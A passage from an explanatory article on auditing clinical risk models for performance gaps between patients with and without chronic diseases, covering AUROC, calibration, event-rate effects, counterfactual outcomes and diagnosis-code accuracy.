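| No disease | No disease | 100 × 900 = 90,000 | 14.1% | 0.74 |
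| Has the disease | No disease | 300 × 900 = 270,000 | 42.2% | 0.88 |
| No disease | Has the disease | 100 × 700 = 70,000 | 10.9% | 0.50 |
| All | All | 640,000 | 100% | 0.77 |

The overall AUROC of 0.77 is higher than the AUROC in either group because it includes the 270,000 pairs in the third row. Those pairs are easy to rank, since the disease triples the event rate and the model gives people with the disease higher scores. An auditor who compares one group's 0.72 with the overall 0.77 will report a gap of 0.05, but the gap between patients with and without the disease is only 0.02.

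The easy pairs can make a nearly useless model look passable. If a model gave everyone with the chronic disease a risk of 30% and everyone else 10%, its AUROC would be 0.5 within each group, no better than guessing, but 0.66 overall.

### The same pattern in a cardiology model

*Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* (Selder, Witteman and colleagues, 2026) describes CHARP, a machine learning model for the heart clinics at Amsterdam UMC, a two-site university hospital. For each outpatient visit, it estimates the chance that the patient will die or have an unplanned cardiac admission within two years. The aim is to find patients whose risk is low enough that the clinic could safely see them less often. The model already scores each day's patients automatically, but doctors don't yet use the results.

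The team tested CHARP on 199,961 past visits. The table gives their results for several overlapping groups. The last column is a new calculation from their figures.

| Group | Event rate | AUROC | Precision-recall area | Brier score | Brier score ÷ score of a constant prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe kidney disease | 42% | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Heart failure | 31% | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.88 |
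| Any kidney disease | 31% | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Diabetes | 28% | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| Ischemic heart disease | 25% | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| High blood pressure | 23% | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| All patients | 17% | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The AUROC is 0.77 overall but between 0.72 and 0.74 in each disease group. It is also 0.72 in people aged 70 or over, so age may account for part of the difference, as it probably does for QRISK3.

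Selder and colleagues don't report the AUROC in patients without each disease, so the true gaps are unknown. In their data, patients with heart failure account for 24% of visits and 44% of events, but both patients have heart failure in only 9% of the pairs used to calculate the overall AUROC. Another 35% of pairs compare a heart failure patient who had an event with a patient who had neither heart failure nor an event. If we guess that the model correctly ranks 86% of those pairs and 62% of the pairs in which only the patient without an event has heart failure, the AUROC in patients without heart failure is about 0.75. The gap would then be 0.03 instead of the apparent 0.05.

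Selder and colleagues conclude that the model performs similarly across the major clinical groups. The AUROCs reasonably support that conclusion as far as ranking patients goes.

### Measures that move with the event rate

The other columns are harder to compare between groups. The precision-recall area, for example, depends on the event rate, because a random ranking has an area equal to that rate. The model's area is 0.64 in severe kidney disease and 0.42 overall, but the event rates are 0.42 and 0.17. Relative to a random ranking, the model therefore does worse in severe kidney disease, where its area is 1.5 times as high, than overall, where it is 2.5 times as high.

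Dividing the area by the event rate doesn't make the comparison fair either, because the highest possible ratio is lower in patients with severe kidney disease. A perfect model has an area of 1, which is only 2.4 times the chance level in that group but about 6 times overall.

*A Threshold-free Prospective Prediction Accuracy Measure for Censored Time to Event Data* (2016) shows the same effect with one score at two time horizons. The event had occurred in 1.3% of people by 20 years and in 4.7% by 35 years. The AUROC rose only from 0.79 to 0.81, while average precision (a version of the precision-recall area) doubled from 0.039 to 0.079. The paper itself uses average precision to compare two scores in the same people, which is fair because the event rate is the same for both. At 20 years, the more detailed score had nearly twice the average precision of the simple one, although its AUROC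 was only 0.03 higher.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and no event as 0. Lower scores are better. The score combines calibration and discrimination, but it also depends heavily on the event rate. If a model gives everyone in a group the group's event rate p, its Brier score is p(1 − p), which rises as p increases to 50% because outcomes become harder to predict.

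CHARP improves on a constant prediction slightly more in patients with severe kidney disease than in all patients, even though its Brier score is much higher in the kidney group (0.20, compared with 0.12 overall). A constant prediction would score 0.243 in the kidney group and 0.140 overall, so the ratio of CHARP's score to the constant prediction's is 0.82 in the kidney group and 0.86 overall.

The difference is small, and the inputs to that calculation are rounded. With a Brier score rounded to 0.20, the kidney ratio could be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.84, and the overall ratio could be from 0.82 to 0.89. Selder and colleagues also give the overall score to three decimals, as 0.119 in one place and 0.118 in another, which puts the overall ratio at about 0.84 or 0.85. The reversal therefore probably holds, but by a small margin. It also doesn't happen in every group. The heart failure ratio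 is 0.88, worse than the overall ratio, so the event rate doesn't explain all of that group's poor Brier score.

Selder and colleagues warn that the differences in Brier score largely reflect event rates and aren't evidence of miscalibration in particular groups. The differences don't show good calibration in those groups either, and the team checked calibration only in the full cohort, where predicted and actual event rates agreed closely.

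### Adjusting AUROC for case mix

Case mix is how risk is spread among the patients in a group. Stern (2021), in *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models*, argues that when comparing risk models, AUROC may be more useful as a measure of this spread than of discrimination. Even perfectly accurate risk estimates can't separate future events from non-events very well if everyone in a group has a risk between 25% and 35%, but they can if risks range from 1% to 90%.

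A group's event rate is different from how much risk varies among its patients. In *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis*, AUROC was lower in groups with more events, though the confidence intervals overlapped in 20 of the 21 comparisons between groups. In CHARP, the severe kidney disease group has the highest event rate of the disease groups and ties for the highest AUROC, perhaps because risk varies more among those patients.

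An artificial example in Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2020), *Model-based ROC (mROC) curve*, shows that a model's AUROC can fall substantially when patients vary less, even if its predictions are correct. The model has a single input and predicts everyone's risk correctly, with an AUROC of 0.740. In a population where the input varies half as much, the predictions are still correct, but the AUROC drops to 0.641. In another population, the input varies as much as it did originally but has half the effect on the log odds, so the model's predictions are too extreme. The AUROC is again 0.641, and an auditor who saw only that number couldn't tell whether the predictions were correct.

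Sadatsafavi and colleagues separate the two cases by calculating the AUROC a group would have if its predicted risks were right. They treat a patient with a predicted risk of 30% as three tenths of an event and seven tenths of a non-event:

expected AUROC = Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)c(pᵢ, pⱼ) / Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)

The sums run over all pairs of patients, p is the predicted risk, and c is 1 if pᵢ is higher than pⱼ, one half if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The formula doesn't use the outcomes. If a disease group's actual AUROC is low but matches the expected AUROC, case mix can explain the low value. If the actual AUROC is lower than expected, the predicted risks are wrong for that group.

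For the 1,000 hospital patients in the earlier three-row table, the model predicted 13, 35 and 35 deaths and 637, 245 and 35 survivors across its three risk levels. If those predictions had been right, the AUROC would have been 0.82. It was only 0.74 because the predictions were too extreme, which also gave the calibration slope of 0.71.

A match between the two AUROCs doesn't prove that the predictions are right. If a model doubles everyone's odds, the actual AUROC stays the same and the expected one hardly changes. The auditor must also check that the total number of predicted events is right. Sadatsafavi and colleagues prove that if the totals agree and the whole expected and actual ROC curves agree, then predicted and actual risks match at every level of predicted risk. (The AUROC is the area under such a curve, and two different curves can have equal areas.)

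They tried the method on flare-ups in people with COPD, building two models on 1,074 patients from one trial and testing them on 832 from another. The model for flare-ups of any severity ranked patients by risk less well in the second trial than in the first. The expected curve had barely moved, so case mix wasn't responsible. The model was overestimating risk. The model for severe flare-ups had an AUROC of 0.69 in both trials, close to the expected 0.71, with no clear sign of miscalibration, though only 73 patients in the test group had a severe flare-up, so the test could have missed a moderate error. Both trials enrolled only people with COPD, but the researchers note that auditors can make the same comparison between groups within one dataset.

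### Reweighting the comparison group

Even a model fit perfectly to unlimited data can perform better in some groups than in others. Pfohl and colleagues examined several ways groups can differ, such as in their inputs, in how common the outcome is, or in how the inputs relate to the outcome. They found that the best possible model was not guaranteed to perform equally well on average in every group under any of these differences.

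One proposed method compares each group with a population that resembles it. To compare people with COPD to all patients, an auditor first picks a characteristic to hold constant, such as the risk score. The auditor then estimates each patient's chance of having COPD given that score and weights each patient by it, so that the weighted population has the same distribution of scores as the COPD group. If the performance gap disappears after weighting, the difference in scores can explain it. If the gap remains, the same score corresponds to a different risk in people with COPD.

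Holding the model's inputs constant instead tests whether COPD still matters once the inputs are known. Because the result depends on which characteristic is held constant, Pfohl and colleagues recommend choosing it based on what is known about the disease and reporting the ordinary comparison too.

The method can hide a model's flaws. Suppose a model predicts poorly for people with high creatinine, most of whom have kidney disease. After weighting on the inputs, the comparison population will also have high creatinine, and the model will do just as badly there. The performance gap will disappear, even though a better model would help kidney patients most. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which is serious for rare diseases because models are most likely to fit those patients badly.

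### Ranking patients from different groups

A within-group AUROC also doesn't show whether a model underestimates risk for the whole group, which matters when patients from different groups are ranked on one list. If a model halves the predicted risk of everyone with cirrhosis, their order relative to each other stays the same, and so does the AUROC within the group. But they will rank too low on a list of all the hospital's patients.

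The cross-group AUROCs, in the third and fourth rows of the table with 640,000 pairs, can show this. The 0.50 in the fourth row means that, given a patient without the disease who will have the event and a patient with the disease who won't, the model ranks the first higher only half the time. Even a correct model can produce this figure, because many people with the disease have a high risk but don't have the event. Equal cross-group figures are therefore a poor target when one group has a much higher event rate.

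The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of groups. Five diseases plus a group with none of them give 36 figures, even if nobody has two of the diseases. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, propose one figure per group, calculated from every pair that includes at least one member of the group. In the invented hospital, this figure would be 0.77 for patients with the disease and 0.79 for those without. The metric is convenient, but it averages the 0.88 and the 0.50 into both numbers, so a reader can't tell the direction of the model's errors.

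They tested PREVENT, a newer American score for heart attack and stroke, on 166,088 people, comparing them by insurance, race and ethnicity. Among publicly insured people, the within-group AUROC was 0.68. Adding the pairs that involve other groups raised it to 0.83. Adding those pairs lowered the concordance index, which also accounts for when events happen, from 0.68 to 0.63. In their own results, then, the score appears to rank publicly insured people well against others by AUROC but poorly by the concordance index.

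Differences in follow-up could cause some of this, because the concordance index excludes a pair of patients if one leaves the records without an event before the other has one. Wang and colleagues don't test that explanation. They describe the two sets of results as related but not identical, which understates the reversal. They caution that the measure is very uncertain for small groups and does not capture calibration. Until someone explains the reversal, the separate cross-group figures are safer to use.

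### Calibration within a group

Calibration most directly checks whether a predicted risk of, say, 20% means the same thing in people with and without a disease. Unlike AUROC, it can be compared between groups with different case mix. Pfohl and colleagues show that the best possible model is calibrated in every group if its inputs include group membership, or if membership adds no information about the outcome beyond those inputs.

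An auditor can start with the observed-to-expected ratio in each group and then compare predicted and actual risks at several levels, because errors can cancel out in the ratio, as they could in the pneumonia patients who had cancer.

Good calibration alone isn't enough. The model that gave 30% to everyone with the disease and 10% to everyone else is perfectly calibrated in both groups, but it can't help a doctor judge which of two patients with the disease is at higher risk. A fair comparison therefore needs to report both calibration and discrimination within each group, with the expected AUROC beside the actual one.

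Calibration summaries that discard the direction of the error can make a group seem worse calibrated than all other patients merely because the others are more numerous and varied. One common summary measures the area between a group's calibration curve and the ideal line. Random noise makes a small group's curve more jagged, which increases the area. Among the other patients, overestimates in one subgroup can cancel underestimates in another, which makes their area smaller. The observed-to-expected ratio at least shows whether the model overestimates or underestimates a group's risk overall.

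### Choosing a measure for the decision

*Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily the choice of measure can change which method looks best. It compared several ways of making an intensive care mortality model fairer, testing them on 4,400 stays. One method, which gives some patients more weight in training, missed most deaths even though it had high accuracy, a good AUROC and almost no false alarms in any demographic group. Its median sensitivity across ethnic groups was only about 15% to 45%, compared with about 70% to 96% for the original model and the other methods. Someone who looked only at accuracy, AUROC and false alarms might have chosen it.

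If a care program fills a fixed number of places from one ranked list, what matters most is who ranks high enough to get a place. The auditor can count how many of each group's events occur in the selected patients, and use calibration and the cross-group AUROCs to find out why the program misses more of one group's events. The within-group AUROC matters less, unless the program reserves places for people with a particular disease.

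An alert fires when a patient's score reaches a threshold, so the auditor should compare sensitivity, positive predictive value and the number of false alerts between groups at the threshold the hospital uses. A model can have a good AUROC and still produce many false alerts, as NEWS did in patients with type 2 respiratory failure.

When doctors offer a treatment above a certain risk, a model's calibration matters most near that threshold. If the threshold for a statin is a 10% ten-year risk of heart disease, a patient whose true risk is 30% qualifies even if the model predicts 40%. But a prediction of 12% for a patient whose true risk is 8% changes the decision. Net benefit summarizes such decisions in one number by subtracting the harm of needless treatment from the gain of justified treatment.

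CHARP needs its closest check at low predicted risks, because the clinic wants to identify people who can safely wait longer between visits. The clinic should check how many heart failure patients with a low predicted risk went on to die or need admission. Calibration at low predicted risks, measured separately for each disease, would show this, whereas the AUROC of 0.72 and the Brier score of 0.19 do not.

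### Repeated alerts

In intensive care, a model may calculate a new risk every few minutes. Sensitivity can then mean either the share of moments before an emergency that the model flags or the share of emergencies it catches. A model can flag few of those moments and still catch most emergencies, because one timely alert is enough.

*FAMEWS* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2024) presents a free tool for auditing medical early-warning systems. Users can define groups by comorbidity, reason for admission or other characteristics. The tool measures the share of events preceded by at least one correct alert, the time between the first correct alert and the event, and the usual error rates.

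Their sample audit covers a Swiss model that warns of circulatory failure, in which the blood no longer supplies the organs properly. Of the 5,086 test patients, 1,173 had at least one episode. The model flagged only about 20% of the time steps that should have triggered an alert, but it detected about 80% of the episodes. The next table groups patients by reason for admission rather than comorbidity, but it shows how much the measures can differ. Each figure compares a group with all other patients.

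| Measure | Neurological patients | Cardiovascular patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients (with an episode) | 1,468 (92) | 1,891 (666) |
| AUROC | 0.023 higher | 0.045 lower |
| Share of episodes detected | 35 percentage points lower | 8 points higher |
| False-positive rate per time step | 1.0 point lower | 0.7 points higher |
| Precision-recall area | 0.233 lower | 0.028 higher |
| Same area, corrected for event rate | 0.117 higher | 0.084 lower |

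The model's AUROC is higher than average in neurological patients and lowest in cardiovascular patients. But the model detected only 48% of the neurological patients' episodes. Their scores are generally low, averaging 0.13 at the time steps that should have triggered an alert, far below the alert threshold of 0.445. The model ranks these patients' risk well, but a threshold that suits other patients is too high for them.

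The definition of an episode may also be at fault. It uses blood pressure and lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. Hoche and colleagues found that neurological patients' typical blood pressure was 14 mmHg higher than other patients', and they question whether one definition of circulatory failure suits both groups. If it doesn't, a lower threshold would make the model better at predicting wrongly defined episodes.

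Lead time should be compared separately, because a correct alert can come too late to help. An emergency three hours into a stay allows at most three hours' warning, so the tool compares only episodes with similar time available beforehand. Among episodes with 6 to 12 hours available, the median warning was 158 minutes in neurological patients and about 405 minutes in the rest. With more than 12 hours available, cardiovascular patients had the shortest median warning, at 20 minutes. These medians exclude missed episodes, so a model that detects only the slow, obvious emergencies in one group can have a long lead time there. Reports should therefore always give the detection rate alongside lead time.

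As with NEWS, false alerts are easy to underestimate here. The false-positive rate applies to every time step, so even a rate below 1% can add up to many false alerts. The number of false alerts per patient per day would be more useful to a nurse, but the sample audit doesn't report it.

The last row of the table corrects for the event rate, and the same correction works for positive predictive value. Suppose an alert has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 75% in two groups of 1,000 patients, with event rates of 30% and 10%. In the first group it flags 210 patients correctly and 175 wrongly, a positive predictive value of 55%. In the second it flags 70 correctly and 225 wrongly, or 24%. To correct the second figure, Hoche and colleagues multiply its false positives by

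s = (1/0.30 − 1) / (1/0.10 − 1) = 0.26

This leaves about 58 false positives and a positive predictive value of 55%, the same as in the first group. The correction shows that the model makes errors at the same rate in both groups. But it doesn't reduce the workload of staff treating the second group, who will still find that three out of four alerts are false, so the uncorrected figure belongs in the audit too. Hoche and colleagues likewise advise asking clinicians whether it makes sense to treat two groups as if they had equal event rates.

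Some of the tool's results deserve caution. The sample audit rates each of the five age groups as worse calibrated than the rest of the patients, but better on corrected negative predictive value (the share of unflagged cases that are free of the event). The calibration result is expected when each small group is compared with a larger, pooled one. The tool also tests whether differences are significant by comparing 100 random resamples of the patients on each side. Drawing more resamples would make almost any difference significant without adding patients, so the size of a difference and its confidence interval are better guides.

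### Comparing predictions with untreated outcomes

All the measures so far compare predictions with outcomes, but treatment can change outcomes, as it probably did for the pneumonia patients with asthma.

Neher and Wolfson deal with this by changing the outcome in their measure of calibration:

δ⁰(z) = E[Y⁰ − ŝ | Z = z]

Y⁰, the outcome a patient would have had without the treatment, replaces the actual outcome Y. As before, ŝ is the predicted risk and z is the group. The model is counterfactually calibrated if δ⁰ is zero in every group.

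An auditor can't observe Y⁰, the outcome without treatment, in a treated patient, so it has to be estimated from similar untreated ones. Suppose 1,000 people have a disease, half of them severely. Without treatment, 30% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones would die. The model predicts these risks exactly, for a total of 200 expected deaths. A drug halves the risk, and doctors give it to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. As a result, 135 people die, the observed-to-expected ratio is 0.68, and the model appears badly wrong.

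The death rate among the 500 untreated patients is 14%, well below the predicted 20%, because most of them have mild disease. Looking only at this rate therefore doesn't solve the problem. Only one in five severe cases went untreated, so each untreated severe case counts as five patients, and each untreated mild case counts as 1.25. The untreated group had 30 deaths among severe cases and 40 among mild ones, so the weighted total is 30 × 5 + 40 × 1.25 = 200 deaths. This matches the prediction, so δ⁰ is zero.

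Neher and Wolfson combine this weighting with a second model that predicts the outcome without treatment. In its standard form, the estimate for each patient is

Ŷ⁰ = m(Z) + [(1 − D) / (1 − e(Z))] × [Y − m(Z)]

Z is all the patient's recorded characteristics, D is 1 if the patient got the treatment and 0 otherwise, e(Z) is the estimated chance of treatment, and m(Z) is the estimated risk without it. For treated patients, the estimate is m(Z). For untreated patients, the second term corrects m(Z) using their actual outcomes. Statisticians call the method doubly robust because it gives the right average in large samples if either e(Z) or m(Z) is correct.

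It rests on four assumptions:

- The recorded outcome of an untreated patient is the outcome that patient would have had without treatment. This fails if "untreated" patients received something similar under another name.
- Every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated. If all severe cases get the drug, there is nobody to stand in for them.
- The records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.
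- At least one of the two models, for treatment or for outcome, is correct.

The third assumption is the hardest to defend with hospital records. Doctors often decide to treat patients because they look ill in ways that nobody records. The untreated patients are then healthier than their records suggest, so the estimate of untreated risk is too low and a correct model seems to overestimate risk. If doctors rely on these unrecorded signs more for people with COPD than for other patients, the bias will differ between the groups and create a gap that doesn't come from the model.

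Neher and Wolfson consider the method most convincing in randomized trials, where chance decides the treatment. They applied it to 30,510 heart attack patients from the GUSTO-I trial, who had received one of two clot-dissolving drugs. They defined Y⁰ as death within 30 days on one of these drugs, streptokinase, so the "untreated" condition was a standard treatment. An auditor can choose any reference condition but should name it.

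The right choice depends on what the prediction is for. Selder and colleagues point out that CHARP predicts outcomes under current care, and that close follow-up may be keeping some patients stable. A heart failure patient's predicted risk might be low because of the visits that the clinic is thinking of dropping. The relevant Y⁰ is the outcome with longer gaps between visits, which can't be estimated from old records unless enough similar patients already had long gaps for reasons unrelated to their health. After testing the model, the team plans to run a randomized trial, which would supply those patients.

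## Defining disease groups and allowing for small numbers

Every comparison so far assumes that the auditor knows which patients have the disease. Health records show this only indirectly, through diagnosis codes, problem lists, prescriptions and test results, and each source misses some patients and wrongly includes others. Even with a good definition, the group may be so small that chance could create an apparent gap or hide a real one.

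### How records identify COPD and heart failure

Most audits start from diagnosis codes, which hospitals record mainly for billing. *Accuracy of heart failure ascertainment using routinely collected healthcare data* (Goonasekera, Offer and colleagues, 2024) pooled 21 studies that checked codes for existing heart failure against a better source, usually the patient's notes. On average, the codes identified 63.7% of patients with heart failure and correctly left out 98.1% of those without it. More than a third of heart failure patients would therefore end up in an audit's comparison group. Coding varies a lot between places, though, and the codes identified 31% of heart failure patients in a New Zealand study but about 80% in a Canadian one.

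Doctors also keep a problem list, a running list of the patient's current illnesses. *Accuracy of the electronic health record's problem list in describing multimorbidity* (King, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) compared this list with the full records of 200 older heart failure patients in an American emergency department. When the list included chronic lung disease, it was right 98% of the time, but it missed 24% of the patients who had the disease. The true figures may be worse, because the reviewers could see the problem list and most of the notes contained text copied automatically from it.

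Prescriptions and tests can confirm a diagnosis code or replace a missing one. In *Validation of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease recording* (2014), Quint, Müllerova and colleagues asked British family doctors about patients whose records suggested COPD, and two lung specialists reviewed the replies. The specialists confirmed the disease in 86.5% of patients with a COPD code. Also requiring a breathing test and COPD drugs helped little, raising this to 89.4%. Among patients with symptoms such as a cough but no code, 12.2% had COPD.

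How many COPD diagnoses are wrong depends on what counts as proof of the disease. In *Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* (Fiore, Ricci and colleagues, 2023), spirometry, the breathing test that shows whether the airways are narrowed, did not confirm 42% of doctors' COPD diagnoses overall, and 25.5% in three studies of hospital inpatients. But the Swedish study *Risk of exacerbations, hospitalisation, and mortality in adults* leaves open whether patients with unconfirmed diagnoses are misdiagnosed, since they are typically older smokers with breathlessness.

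Requiring spirometry to confirm COPD may also produce a very different group of patients. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pulmonary function report capture and rule-based text indexing*, found a lung function report for only 10.8% of 2,981 patients with recorded COPD at a Shanghai hospital. Others may have had the test elsewhere. Reports were scarcer for women, people over 80 and patients with respiratory failure, so an audit of confirmed cases would leave out many of the sickest patients. The recorded diagnosis is the more useful definition if the purpose is to tell doctors how far to trust a score when they see COPD in the record.

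### Only what was known before the prediction

Hospitals finalize a stay's diagnosis codes after discharge, so the codes can reflect what happened during the stay. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict death in hospital from these codes alone, using 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital. The best model's AUROC was 0.976, partly because the codes included brain death and palliative care. Of 92 published models that predict events within an admission, 37 used that admission's codes as inputs.

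The same hindsight can distort a disease group. Suppose a model predicts 100 deaths among 1,000 patients with heart failure on record before admission, and 100 die. Doctors find heart failure in another 200 patients only because they get worse and have a heart scan. The model predicts 20 deaths among them, and 60 die. In an audit based on discharge codes, there would be 160 deaths against 120 predicted, a ratio of 1.33, and the model would appear to underestimate risk in heart failure. But the extra 200 were coded because they got worse, and the audit leaves out patients with undiagnosed heart failure who stayed stable.

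The bias can also be in the opposite direction. In one of Ramadan and colleagues' models, a code for a scratched cornea was among the most useful inputs, perhaps because staff record minor problems mainly when a patient is stable. If they record mild chronic diseases the same way, patients with those codes will look healthier than they are.

Some hospitals mark which diagnoses were present on admission, but coders add these marks after assigning the codes, so the marks have the same problem. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using codes from earlier admissions or a dated problem list. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) left out all diagnosis codes because nobody could verify that they existed 48 hours into the stay, when the model made its prediction. The at-risk group in Pimentel and colleagues' study of NEWS is open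 to this bias because it included patients with a relevant code from the current admission.

A smaller problem with using only earlier records is that patients new to the hospital have no earlier codes, so the auditor can't tell whether they have the disease. These patients should form a separate group, because counting them as free of disease would add newcomers, some of whom have the disease, to the comparison group.

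### What wrong labels do to a gap

Suppose a model underestimates risk by 5 percentage points in patients with COPD and is right on average for everyone else. If only 85% of the patients labeled with COPD have it, the average error in the labeled group is 0.85 × 5, or 4.25 points. If 95% of the unlabeled patients are free of COPD, the remaining 5% give that group an average error of 0.25 points. The audit finds a gap of 4 points instead of 5. In general,

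observed gap = true gap × (PPV + NPV − 1)

Here PPV is the share of labeled patients who have the disease, and NPV (negative predictive value) is the share of unlabeled patients who don't. If PPV is 0.85 and NPV is 0.95, 80% of the gap remains. If they add up to 1, the labels carry no information about the disease and the gap disappears. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) derives the same kind of scaling for measures of fairness.

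The next table shows the formula applied to King and colleagues' problem lists and to hospital codes from *Validity of diagnoses, procedures, and laboratory data in Japanese administrative data*.

| Label | PPV | NPV | Share of the gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic lung disease, US problem list | 98.3% | 87.2% | 86% |
| Heart failure, Japanese codes | 75.9% | 96.5% | 72% |
| Mild liver disease, Japanese codes | 61.5% | 95.4% | 57% |
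| Chronic lung disease, Japanese codes | 50.0% | 93.9% | 44% |
| High blood pressure, US problem list | 100% | 33.3% | 33% |

The figure for Japanese lung disease codes is very uncertain because only 18 patients had one. In the last row, every labeled patient had high blood pressure, but so did most unlabeled patients, because 90% of these heart failure patients had it.

Coding with the same sensitivity and specificity can hide more of the gap where a disease is rare. With the average values that Goonasekera and colleagues found, about 75% of the gap would remain in a hospital where 10% of patients have heart failure. Only 40% would remain in a population where 2% do, because most of the patients labeled with heart failure wouldn't have it. Missed patients matter less because they are a small part of a large comparison group. In one Australian study in the review, coding identified only 40%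 of the heart failure patients, but its PPV of 91% and NPV of 97% would preserve 88% of the gap. Missing so many patients would still make the disease group smaller.

The formula works for average errors, such as δ. For a gap in sensitivity, the auditor needs the PPV and NPV among patients who had the event, which may differ from the overall values. AUROC has no such simple formula because it compares pairs of patients.

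It also assumes that coding errors are unrelated to the model's errors. Among patients who have COPD, the model's average error must be the same whether or not COPD is recorded, and the same must be true among patients without COPD. This may not hold. In King and colleagues' data, the problem list missed an average of 0.5 conditions in patients with two and 2.9 in patients with eight. The missed cases of any one disease therefore probably include many very ill people, for whom the model may be least accurate.

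Wrong labels can even create a gap. *How Accurate Is the Diagnosis of "Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease"* points out that doctors can easily mistake heart failure for COPD. Suppose that 15% of the patients with a COPD label really have heart failure instead, and that nobody else does. If the model underestimates risk by 10 points in heart failure and is right for everyone else, the audit will show a gap of 1.5 points for COPD, even though the model is right for patients who really have COPD. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, a study of insurance pricing, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) found that guessing customers' race from their names and addresses usually shrinks the estimated gaps between groups, but can enlarge them when the wrong guesses are related to prices.

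An auditor can estimate PPV and NPV by reading the full records of a random sample of labeled and unlabeled patients. Quint and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 77 patients per definition to estimate the PPV to within 8 points. The auditor can then correct the observed gap by dividing it and its confidence interval by (PPV + NPV − 1). Comparing the model's errors in correctly and wrongly labeled patients from the sample also gives a rough check of the assumption.

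### Patients with several diseases

The heart failure patients in King and colleagues' study had an average of 5.4 other chronic conditions, and 38% had chronic lung disease. An auditor who compares patients with and without heart failure, and then patients with and without COPD, will count many of the same people in both disease groups, so an error that comes from one disease will also show up under the other. Making a separate group for each combination of diseases isn't practical either, because five diseases make 32 combinations, most with very few patients.

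A regression can separate the diseases without splitting the patients:

log odds of the event = L + a + b₁D₁ + … + b₅D₅ + c × age + d × sex

L is the log odds that the model predicted for the patient. It enters as an offset, so its coefficient is fixed at 1. Each D is 1 if the patient has that disease and 0 otherwise. If the model's predictions are right for everyone, the estimates of all the other coefficients will differ from zero only by chance.

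Suppose the coefficient for heart failure is 0.4. Since e^0.4 is about 1.5, the ratio of actual to predicted odds is about 1.5 times as high in heart failure patients as in patients without heart failure who have the same age, sex and other diseases. If the model is right for those other patients, a heart failure patient with a predicted risk of 10% has a true risk of about 14%.

The age term helps show how much of a gap is due to age, a question that Kartoun and colleagues left open for heart failure. The auditor should also fit the regression without age and sex, because a wrong prediction affects a heart failure patient whatever its cause.

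Using L as an offset fixes its coefficient at 1, which assumes that the model's predictions are neither too extreme nor too close together. If they are too extreme for everyone, the model overestimates risk in high-risk patients. Many of these patients have heart failure, so the heart failure coefficient will be negative even if the disease has nothing to do with the error. A simple check is to let the regression estimate the coefficient of L. The regression also assumes that errors add up on the log-odds scale when a patient has two diseases. An auditor can add an interaction term for a common pair, such as heart failure and kidney disease, but five diseases make ten pairs, and few datasets have enough events for all of them. The regression measures only calibration, so discrimination needs a separate comparison.

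### How much could be chance

Suppose a disease group has 300 patients, 30 of whom have the event, and the model's AUROC among them is 0.75. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.85, so the model could be poor or good. If the model predicted 30 events, the observed-to-expected ratio would be 1.0, with an interval from about 0.7 to 1.4. The width of these intervals depends mainly on the number of events, so adding 2,700 patients who had no event would barely narrow the AUROC interval.

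To compare two groups, the auditor needs an interval for the difference between them. The bootstrap is a simple way to get one:

1. Draw a random sample of patients from each group, with replacement, as large as the original group.
2. Calculate the measure in both samples and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

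If patients have several visits or predictions, the auditor should draw whole patients, because one patient's results tend to resemble each other.

Checking whether the two groups' intervals overlap can't replace calculating an interval for the difference. If one group's AUROC is 0.70 and the other's is 0.80, each give or take 0.06, the intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference runs from about 0.015 to 0.185, which excludes zero. Hubel and colleagues relied on overlapping intervals for their null results in women with breast cancer, which is another reason to treat those results with care.

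Auditors can calculate in advance how many patients they need. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) describes the standard approach, developed by Riley and colleagues: choose the maximum width of the confidence intervals, then calculate the sample size needed to achieve it. For a disease group with an event rate of 10%, standard formulas give about 900 patients (90 events) to estimate the observed-to-expected ratio to within roughly 20%, and about 1,300 patients (130 events) to estimate an AUROC of 0.75 to within 0.05. If 5% of a hospital's patients have the disease, auditors need records from about 26,000 patients to meet the second target.

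These calculations depend on a guess about how well the model performs, which the audit is meant to measure. The Bayesian version allows for this uncertainty. Analysts can use it to choose a sample size that gives, for example, a 90% chance of a narrow enough interval, and they can set such targets for each group.

### Why finding no gap doesn't show equal performance

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, studied what makes a gap statistically significant. They generated synthetic patients for 16 prediction tasks, such as diabetes and sepsis, and compared groups defined by 15 demographic and social characteristics, such as age, race and income. Their results therefore apply to auditing methods, and the sizes of the gaps are not evidence about real patients or comorbidity.

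Each gap is the largest difference between any two groups in either sensitivity or false-positive rate. The gap by race was 0.27 and was statistically significant in 11 of the 16 tasks, while the smaller gap by access to food, 0.19, was significant in all 16. The smallest racial group had only about nine patients with the event, compared with 123 in the smaller of the two food groups.

Roy and colleagues then calculated the smallest gap that each comparison could reliably detect:

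detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

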